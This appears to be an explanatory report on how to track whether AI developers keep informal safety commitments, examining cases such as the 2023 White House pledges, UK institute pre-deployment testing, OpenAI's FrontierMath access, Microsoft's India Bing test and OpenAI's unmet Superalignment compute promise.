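# Tracking whether AI developers keep informal commitments made to outside parties

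## What is an informal commitment, and what would it take to check one?

Companies that build advanced AI systems make promises about how they will test, secure and release those systems. They publish some of these promises in documents they adopt as their own rules. Others are less formal, such as an executive's assurance in a meeting, a policy team's reply to a senator's letter, or a joint pledge that a chief executive signs with other firms. Governments, researchers and partner organisations plan around such promises, and a few later try to check whether the company kept its word. Often they cannot tell, because the record is private or because the wording did not specify what would count as keeping the promise.

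Informal commitments matter a good deal in the United States. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation and that President Donald Trump opposes it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. Each company is to set up internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board review the auditors' reports, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

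### Promises, policies, laws and opinions

An *informal commitment* is a promise that a company makes to an outside person or body, the *recipient*, in any form other than its adopted policies. Even a pledge signed by a president is informal in this sense, because the company made it to an outside party and did not adopt it as one of its own policies.

The main example of a *formal policy* in AI is the *safety framework*, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two such documents and distinguishes them by purpose on its page about voluntary commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Its Frontier Compliance Framework exists to meet SB 53, a California statute on frontier AI, and other regulatory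 requirements. Anthropic can rewrite the first as it sees fit, but it cannot change the law that the second has to meet.

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that no law requires. It can be formal, like the Responsible Scaling Policy, or informal, like the September 2026 accord. The US Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that break promises to consumers, including those made in blog posts, according to a law firm's note, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*.

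Much of what companies tell outsiders is not a promise. If an executive forecasts that the next model will be safer than the last and it isn't, the executive was wrong but broke no promise. If the same executive says "we plan to share our test results", that is a statement of intention, and plans can change. A promise gives up some of that freedom. The recipient may now rely on it, and *reliance* means doing something, or holding off from doing something, because of the promise. For example, a testing institute relies on a company's promise when it turns down other work to keep two weeks free for the company's model. In a blog post, "we plan to" and "we will" sound much alike. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows AI developers' safety practices, advises companies to keep explanations of their plans, whether public or internal, distinct from binding commitments.

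Opinions about regulation are also easily confused with commitments. In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues collected public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in support of proposals such as evaluation by independent auditors. They describe their search as a screening for "public commitments", but supporting a rule that requires audits is not the same as promising to hire an auditor. A company may sincerely want the rule to bind everybody and still be unwilling to go first.

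### Channels and their records

The channel through which a company makes a promise largely decides who can look up the words later.

| Channel | Who can see the record |
|---|---|
| Private talk | The people in the room, and only if somebody took notes |
| Email | The sender and the recipients, unless one of them publishes it or a court orders its release |
| Partnership terms | The parties, who may have agreed to keep the terms confidential |
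| Blog post | Anyone while the page stays up, and afterwards anyone who finds a saved copy |
| Letter | The company and the addressee, plus the public if either releases it |
| Testimony | Anyone, if the hearing was public and a transcript exists |

Private records sometimes become public. The Brennan Center (2025), a US policy institute, emailed companies to ask what they had done about each numbered commitment in agreements they had signed, then published the correspondence online with the names blacked out. The Brennan Center chose to publish, but a recipient who values a continuing relationship with a company may well choose not to.

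### Two joint pledges

Two written pledges come up again and again in any discussion of whether AI companies keep their word. The earlier dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

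1. red-team their models, meaning that people inside and outside the company probe a model for dangerous behaviour;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and from insiders;
4. reward outsiders for finding and reporting vulnerabilities;
5. give users ways to tell that audio or visual content is AI-generated;
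6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI to help with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Where the July 2023 text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed as examples of that frontier. Under that wording, a company behind the leaders could release several new models without any of them being covered. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead sets the threshold at each company's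 own most advanced model. Anyone checking whether a company kept the pledge therefore first needs to know which text it signed.

The pledge has no end date. Companies intend it to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but the text names no one to decide when that has happened. One could argue that a state law such as SB 53 ends some of the eight commitments, or that only an act of Congress can. Trump's rescission of Biden's executive order on AI did not settle this, because, as Wang and colleagues note, it left the companies' commitments in place.

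Other gaps were plain from the start. Some of the commitments call for outside oversight but don't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the companies had promised to red-team their models, but not that the results would affect release decisions. The White House did, however, present the pledge as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

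The second pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers as well as American ones. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework should set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how the company will keep risks below them, and lay out what it will do if it cannot. In the extreme case, the signatories commit not to develop or deploy the model. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

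The Seoul pledge is an informal commitment to adopt a formal policy. Part of it is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has put a framework on its website by the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one at the time of writing, out of the original sixteen signatories and four later ones. Other parts are harder to check. Signatories must be open about how they implement the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Only the company knows what it is withholding, so outsiders can't judge whether the exception applies.

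Still, both pledges are public documents with a list of names attached, so outsiders can check them far more easily than a promise made in an email or a conversation. In March 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed within about a week that Anthropic had taken the 2023 White House commitments off its website, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder, said publicly that the company still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Taking a promise off a web page does not break it, but if this one had existed only in an official's inbox, the watchdog would have had nothing to notice. The well-tracked promises are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and a company's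 record on them may be a poor guide to its record on the rest.

### What a promise needs before anyone can check it

To check a promise, a person has to know who made it, to whom, what the company will do, by when, under what conditions, and what evidence would show that the company did it. The eight White House commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had fulfilled them, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own, in the form of 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two people scored each company separately and agreed on only 363 of 480 initial scores, about three in four. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. They recommend that any future pledge state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it.

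A commitment is hardest to check when it is vague about what the company will do. Vagueness also makes the commitment easier to keep, so keeping it means less. The White House signatories committed "generally" to "protecting children". One company could reasonably take that to mean stopping its model from producing sexual images of minors, and another to mean monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though Meta's platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides the sexual exploitation of children from detection.

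The recipient's identity also matters in practice because the recipient is the one who can release the company from its promise. A testing institute can waive a promise made to it, but it is hard to say who could waive a promise made to "the public".

A condition need not weaken a promise if someone can tell whether it has been met. AI Lab Watch suggests that when a safety measure is burdensome for one company and useless unless all adopt it, the company should promise to act once it is assured that its rivals will too, and should explain how they could give that assurance. Without that explanation, the company could use the condition as an excuse not to act.

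Two invented promises differ in how easily they can be checked. In the first, a company writes to a testing institute: "We will give your staff access to our next flagship model at least 14 days before its public release, unless a government order prevents it, and we will publish the date on which your access began." The company is promising *pre-deployment testing*, in which an outside body tests a model before its release. In the second, an executive of the same company tells the institute's director over dinner, "We'll keep working closely with you on safety."

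| Part | The letter | The dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | The company | The executive, perhaps for the company |
| To whom | The institute | The director, perhaps for the institute |
| What | Access to the next flagship model | "Working closely" |
| By when | 14 days before release | No date |
| Conditions | No government order prevents it | None stated |
| Evidence | The published date, and the institute's own access logs | Two people's memories |

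The executive may have been sincere, but if the company holds one meeting with the institute in the following year, two honest people could disagree about whether it kept its word and have no way to settle the question.

The letter also does not define "flagship", and the company could hand over an early version and keep changing it until release. Ee and O'Brien raised the second problem about the White House pledge, which did not make clear whether outside experts would test the model immediately before deployment or an earlier version of it. A careful recipient would ask the company to clarify both points.

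Finding a real term that passes the test requires looking at an agreement with more legal weight than an informal commitment. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required the nonprofit controlling the company to add, within a year, one director who does not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum and contrary to the intent of the deal, but marks the requirement as met. The critics and the company may still disagree about the purpose of the clause, but they agree that the appointment happened in time.

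### Kept, broken and unknown

A *tracker* is a public record that lists promises and says whether each has been kept. It needs a small set of labels for the state of a promise, or its *status*:

- Pending: the deadline, or the event that triggers the promise, has not arrived.
- Kept: evidence shows that the company did what it promised.
- Broken: evidence shows that it did not, although the promise was due, its conditions held and the recipient had not waived it.
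- Revised: the company has replaced the promise with a different one.
- Released: the recipient has told the company that it need not perform.
- Unknown: the promise is due, and the available evidence does not show whether the company kept it.

In the example of the letter to the testing institute, the promise is pending until the model comes out. If the company then releases the model and neither side publishes anything about access, the company has broken its promise to publish the date. The status of the access promise is unknown, because the institute may have had its full 14 days. If the institute's logs later show that its staff first got access three days before release, the access promise is broken too, unless the institute had agreed to a shorter window and so released the company from the original term.

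A lack of public evidence that a company kept a commitment does not show that the company broke it, so reporting the commitment as broken would be an unsupported accusation. Companies with good news sometimes share it, but not always. Wang and colleagues, who score companies from 0 to 1 on each indicator, define a 0 as a failure to find sufficient public evidence, and they accept that some companies may have complied without publishing anything. Most of the eight White House commitments included no promise to report publicly. The sixth did, and under the first the companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. A company may have good reasons for silence on some of the others. A detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief, and it may have no right to disclose what it has shared with a government.

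Marking silence as no worse than "unknown" has a drawback, because a company that discloses nothing will never be recorded as breaking a promise, while a more open rival may be recorded as breaking several. Wang and colleagues reply that most companies could reveal more than they do without harming security or profit, and that pledges should require them to. A tracker can also ask companies directly. According to the Brennan Center, signatories to an accord on AI and elections had three chances to report their progress: the accord's website, a formal inquiry from Senator Mark Warner, and a direct request from the center. Several took them. For a signatory that ignored all three, the accurate entry is "unknown", with a note of who asked and when. Readers may hold the silence against the company, but it doesn't show whether the company kept its word.

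## What happened to promises made in private talks, emails and partnership terms?

It can be hard to check whether a company kept a private promise, because nobody outside the conversation knows exactly what the company said. Four disputes have left enough public evidence to examine, though much of it comes from one side and some of it is what people heard from colleagues.

### Anthropic and the capability frontier

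In its early years, Anthropic had a reputation among some people who worry about AI risk for wanting to stay near the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time, without moving it. The reasoning was that the company needed strong models for its safety research, but if it launched the strongest model on the market, its rivals would hurry to catch up.

Two people described what they understood Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to have told them about the company's release policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A commenter quoted those words under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described a long talk with Amodei in late October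 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and do safety research on models at or beyond the frontier, but release only "second-best models" and wait for someone else to move first. Gwern thought the first two Claude models fitted this description, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Both accounts are recollections, and Gwern's became public well over a year after the talk. Another participant in the debate later wrote that someone had taken down Moskovitz's original statement, so outsiders now have to rely on quotations.

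Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that the new models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". The commenter who quoted Moskovitz put the two texts side by side and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

The announcement was less of a contradiction than it looked. Most of its comparisons were with the original GPT-4, by then a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version. One reader collected the published results and found that the newer GPT-4 beat Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, on every benchmark for which both had scores. Opus did stand out on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had yet published a GPQA score for the newer GPT-4. So a reader could accept Moskovitz's account in full and still think that Anthropic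 had kept its word, depending on what "meaningfully" meant. But Anthropic's later models have regularly advanced the frontier, so if there was a promise and it remained in force, the company has since broken it.

Anthropic employees who joined the debate said there had been no such promise. A researcher who joined the company in 2023 had tried to understand its strategy before joining, and never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. The researcher recalled a looser idea of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Other employees told a critic that restraint might have been a priority in practice for a while, but was never an explicit commitment. These were personal recollections, and the researcher had not yet joined Anthropic when Gwern and Amodei spoke.

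Some defenders pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023. It lets the company scale up its models only as fast as its safety measures allow, and has no rule against being first. A critic replied that the policy was also compatible with staying behind the frontier. Someone who believed in the earlier restraint could read the whole policy without realising that the restraint no longer applied, if it ever had. AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic whether it considered itself bound by any deployment commitments outside the policy, including this one. The project gave the companies on its list only a week to respond before it published its questions, and it received few answers.

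Critics and defenders have offered several explanations:

- *Misreading.* Amodei described a strategy and his listeners heard a promise. Anthropic's public writing from the period gives this some support. In March 2023 the company explained that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and begun deploying it once the gap to the public state of the art was smaller. That is an account of what it did and why, with no undertaking to do the same again.
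- *Poor communication.* Amodei spoke loosely enough that a careful listener could easily have gone wrong. It counts in favour of this explanation, and against a simple misreading, that two people came away with much the same idea. They may have influenced each other, though, since Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had.
- *A change of mind.* The restraint was real in October 2022 and lapsed afterwards. ChatGPT came out the following month and set off a race, and one observer dates the change to about then. If so, Anthropic revised its position without telling the people it had told about the old one.
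- *Deliberate vagueness.* Amodei reassured people who cared about safety without giving anything up. Critics cite a leaked pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern did not see a contradiction, because a company can train the best model and keep it off the market.

The public record isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. It does show that at least two well-informed listeners believed Anthropic had a policy of restraint, and that the company left the matter unclear when the belief became controversial. Another commenter under *Anthropic AI made the right call* accepted much of the critics' account of what people had believed but still concluded that Anthropic had not violated its deployment commitments. Whether a company is bound by an impression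 it leaves is a separate question from what Amodei said, which only he and the people he spoke to know first-hand.

### Testing for the UK AI Safety Institute

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced "a landmark agreement" under which governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" ahead of their release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Britain's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, would do the country's part of the work.

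This wording is weaker than the promise many people took it for, that the companies would give the institute access to each new model before its release. Two parties can work together on testing just by discussing methods, and the speech set no date by which any company had to hand over a model. Its only deadline was for the institute, which was to build its evaluation process in time for the models due the following year. The companies came closest to a commitment when they agreed "to deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had, which could mean a lot or very little. A government press notice on the testing plan was equally weak, saying that governments and companies "recognised" that both had a crucial role in testing, before and after deployment.

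It was also unclear which companies had agreed. One news report left Elon Musk's xAI off its list of companies that would deepen their access, but UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, included xAI among those that Sunak said had granted the UK privileged access. UKTN also noted that nobody had made clear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The summary at the top of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said "leading AI companies" had agreed to partner with the institute, but named only Google DeepMind.

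Politico reported in April 2024 that the arrangement was not working. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the story in its newsletter, saying that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The center took this as a strong signal that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

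Of the three companies, however, Politico's report showed a missed test only for Anthropic, which had already released Claude 3 without testing by the institute. Politico described OpenAI and Meta as about to release their next models, and its sources said neither had yet given the institute access. If the two companies had promised to share those models before release, they could still do so, although time was short.

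In response, the companies raised practical and jurisdictional concerns. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said the company was working with the institute on how it might be done. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the institute's American counterpart. Unnamed people at the companies worried about intellectual property leaks and slower releases.

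Neither Clark nor Clegg is on record denying that there was an agreement. Readers of the newsletter disagreed about what this meant. One suspected that Politico had misunderstood, or that the story had become exaggerated as people passed it on. In reply, someone defending the newsletter's account argued that companies falsely accused of breaking a promise would surely have said so. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because the companies were still negotiating with the institute and a denial would have publicly contradicted the prime minister. Another commenter, on a different forum, had heard privately from people at the institute and at one of the companies that Politico's story was badly wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models. This is anonymous hearsay and doesn't settle what anyone had promised.

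In the same reply, the writer judged that there had probably been "some kind of verbal or handshake agreement" and that the companies had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating specific written commitments. When someone suggested that the agreement might have been only a summit session on safety testing, the writer agreed that, if so, the companies had not violated it. The newsletter's first paragraph now sets out the evidence for the agreement more clearly.

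Two months after the Politico story, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that the institute had tested a near-final version beforehand and shared its results with the American institute. Such testing was therefore feasible, at least by then, but it is less certain how much it could reveal. AI Lab Watch's founder inferred that the testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic's report described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Testers who can't get past refusals may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

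For models released in 2025 and 2026, evidence of the institute's access would be in the reports companies publish alongside them and in the institute's own evaluations. The relevant details are whether the institute had the model before release, which version it had, and whether the safeguards were on. An evaluation published after launch doesn't by itself show whether the institute had earlier access. Even a perfect record of access since 2024 would not show that the companies had promised it in 2023. They may have given access because they came to see the tests as useful, or because they signed later agreements with clearer terms.

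### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, created to measure what AI models can do. The problems need to stay secret because if a model has seen the answers during training, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Epoch had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors.

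Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known about this support. According to a forum post that The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* described in January 2025, they had believed their work would stay private and only Epoch would use it. Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

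Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post, admitting that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to say so. He also wrote that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as a held-back set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and OpenAI's consent to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not done so consistently.

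The restrictions on Epoch were part of a formal agreement, but according to Besiroglu, OpenAI agreed only orally to limits on what it could do with the problems it owned. One of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to those limits. Another critic was surprised that Epoch hadn't got them in writing.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI employee, denied more than the agreement covered. He said the company had not trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and had not used it "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". He said the team had downloaded the problems long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. His account is specific and he was in a position to know, but it covers only those two models and outsiders can't inspect the records behind it. Epoch's lead mathematician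 also believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

McAleese's second denial matters because a company can gain from a test without training on it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, called the problems "a golden opportunity to validate on". Validating means trying several versions of a model on a set of problems to see which does best. Suppose a company has 20 versions, each able to solve a quarter of such problems, and runs them all on the 250 problems whose solutions it holds. Some will do better by luck, and if their luck is independent, the best will score about 30% on average. A company that announces that score overstates the version's ability by about five points, even though it hasn't trained on any of the problems. Some critics worried less about inflated scores than about a good test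 helping researchers improve their models faster, since they can run it as often as they like. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system.

Epoch can use the held-back set to detect some of this. OpenAI receives the statements of those 50 problems without the solutions, so Epoch can compare a model's score on them with its score on the other 250. If the two sets are equally hard and the model does much better on the 250, prior exposure to the solutions is a likely reason.

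If a model truly solves a quarter of the problems, the chance error in its score on a set of *n* problems is √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*), or about 6 percentage points for 50 problems and 3 for 250. By the usual 95% standard, its scores on the two sets could differ by as much as 13 points in either direction through luck alone, so only a larger gap would be convincing. The comparison would therefore reveal a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but not one that had gained five points from repeated validation.

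The test has other gaps. OpenAI has the problem statements, so it could hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems or train on similar ones. Even a large difference between the scores would not show whether the company had trained on the solutions or used them in some other way, and only training would break the agreement as Besiroglu described it. The held-back set was also unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score, so there was no completed independent check on the oral promise. Besiroglu first wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that they were still developing it, and according to the later clarification, Epoch was "finalizing" it.

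No evidence in the dispute shows that OpenAI broke the promise. If McAleese's account is accurate, the company kept it for o1 and o3, but outsiders do not know whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

OpenAI supplied Microsoft with models, and the two companies reviewed the most capable ones through a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board. Each had therefore promised the other that it would submit to review. They did not publish the terms, but Microsoft (2023) described the process in a statement for the Bletchley Park summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

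Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

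Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this in the report as first printed. He said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor seems slightly inconsistent with Microsoft's own statement that the board's processes went back to 2021. Both could be true if the companies set up the process before giving the board its later form, but then it matters which rules applied in November 2022.

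Public evidence of the test existed long before Kokotajlo spoke. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the company had tested it in India the previous November under the codename "Sidney", and that users had already complained about it. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reported the same discovery and credited it to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Users' complaints can show that a chatbot was running and misbehaved, but not which model it used or whether anyone had approved it.

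The evidence on those points comes from people who worked at OpenAI or sat on its nonprofit board, and from journalists who interviewed them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the nonprofit board. In another episode, Altman told directors that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one.

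In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the India test in The New Yorker, in a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. They wrote that Microsoft gave users in India an early version of ChatGPT even though it had not completed a mandatory safety review. As Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" there. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

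The test came up again that year around the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that McCauley testified the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them.

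These accounts make it more likely than not that Microsoft ran an OpenAI model in India without the approval it was supposed to get. They are not fully independent, since several may come from the same few people. They also differ in detail. Kokotajlo reported what some colleagues believed about the model, Hagey's account names GPT-4, and the New Yorker passage refers to an early version of ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the terms required approval for this trial. A limited trial in one country looks like a "first release", but that phrase comes from a statement Microsoft made a year later, and the rules in force in 2022 may have exempted small tests. A careful tracker would list the status as unknown and include the accounts of a missed review and Microsoft's denial. Three documents could settle the matter: the board's terms from November 2022, its record of approvals, and Microsoft's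 log of which model served users in India.

If the promise was Microsoft's, OpenAI could have waived it. Kokotajlo claims that the joint board did nothing, but doing nothing after the fact is not the same as waiving the promise by telling a partner that it need not comply. By these accounts, OpenAI's chief executive also had not told the nonprofit directors, who were responsible for overseeing the company, that there was anything to waive.

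The story became public partly because Kokotajlo, when he left OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He was prepared to give up equity he valued at about $1.7 million to remain free to speak. OpenAI has since said that it never took back vested equity from former employees and would release them from such agreements.

### No agreed text

No one has published a text that both sides accept as the promise in any of these cases, and the resulting disputes differ. In the Anthropic and UK institute cases, people disagree about whether the companies promised anything. Epoch acknowledges OpenAI's promise about FrontierMath, but people dispute how much it covered and how anyone could verify it. Microsoft acknowledges the joint review process but denied that the test in India involved a model the board had to review.

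The usual status labels, "kept", "broken" and "unknown", fit the Anthropic and UK cases poorly because they all imply that a promise was made. Listing Moskovitz's account as a commitment of unknown status would favor his side, and omitting it would favor Anthropic's. It would be fairer to record who says the promise was made, who denies it, and which of them was present.

A speaker can easily prevent some of this confusion by saying whether a statement is a commitment. During the FrontierMath row, people asked an Epoch employee whether AI companies would get access to the organisation's next benchmark. The employee gave a best guess that it would stay private, but added, "I'm not making a public commitment on behalf of Epoch." Some readers would have preferred a promise, but the disclaimer made clear that they hadn't received one.

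## What happened to promises made in blog posts, letters and testimony?

When a company makes a promise in public, its exact words are on record. People still disagree about what the words mean, and the company usually holds most of the evidence about what it did afterwards. For example, OpenAI's best-known public promise gave an exact percentage, but the team it was meant to fund never learned how much that came to.

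### 20% of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team needed this compute, mostly time on specialised chips, to run its larger experiments. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

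The words "secured to date" fix the base at what OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it bought later don't count. The promise is much less clear about how the 20% would be divided "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never found out whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total then doubled every year. Its compute certainly grew, but the rate is an assumption. The table gives the team's units under each reading, with its share of OpenAI's total for that year in brackets. The figures for the last reading are based on an assumed 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

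| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20% each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 5% a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| Mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |

If the total tripled every year instead of doubling, the most generous reading would amount to 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years, and the other two would each amount to 0.5%. Someone who remembered the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would have expected 300 units in the doubling case, 15 times the amount under either of the smaller readings.

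The first reading seems the most natural, because a company that sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years still has those chips in the second year. But OpenAI could also have been thinking of compute as a budget to spend once, in which case 5% a year is a fair way to spread it over the four years.

The team lasted less than a year, so only the first column of the table can be compared with what happened. Kahn's sources said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget and that senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. According to an April 2026 New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. Those are shares of a growing total, so they aren't quite comparable with shares of the July 2023 base. But even if OpenAI's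 total averaged 150 units over that first year, the team would have had between 1.5 and 3 units, well below the 20 units of the first reading and below the 5 of the second.

It fits the third reading, under which a company could give the team almost nothing for three years and still keep its promise. But Kahn's source offered this as one of several things the wording might mean, and did not describe it as OpenAI's plan. The New Yorker's account makes such a plan less likely. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained about the shortage to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected OpenAI to deliver the bulk of it in 2027, she would presumably have told him to wait.

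A researcher on the team also told The New Yorker that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The quality of the chips matters because OpenAI never specified a unit. Suppose a company has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. If the company gives a team all the old chips, the team has 20% of the chips but less than 8% of the compute.

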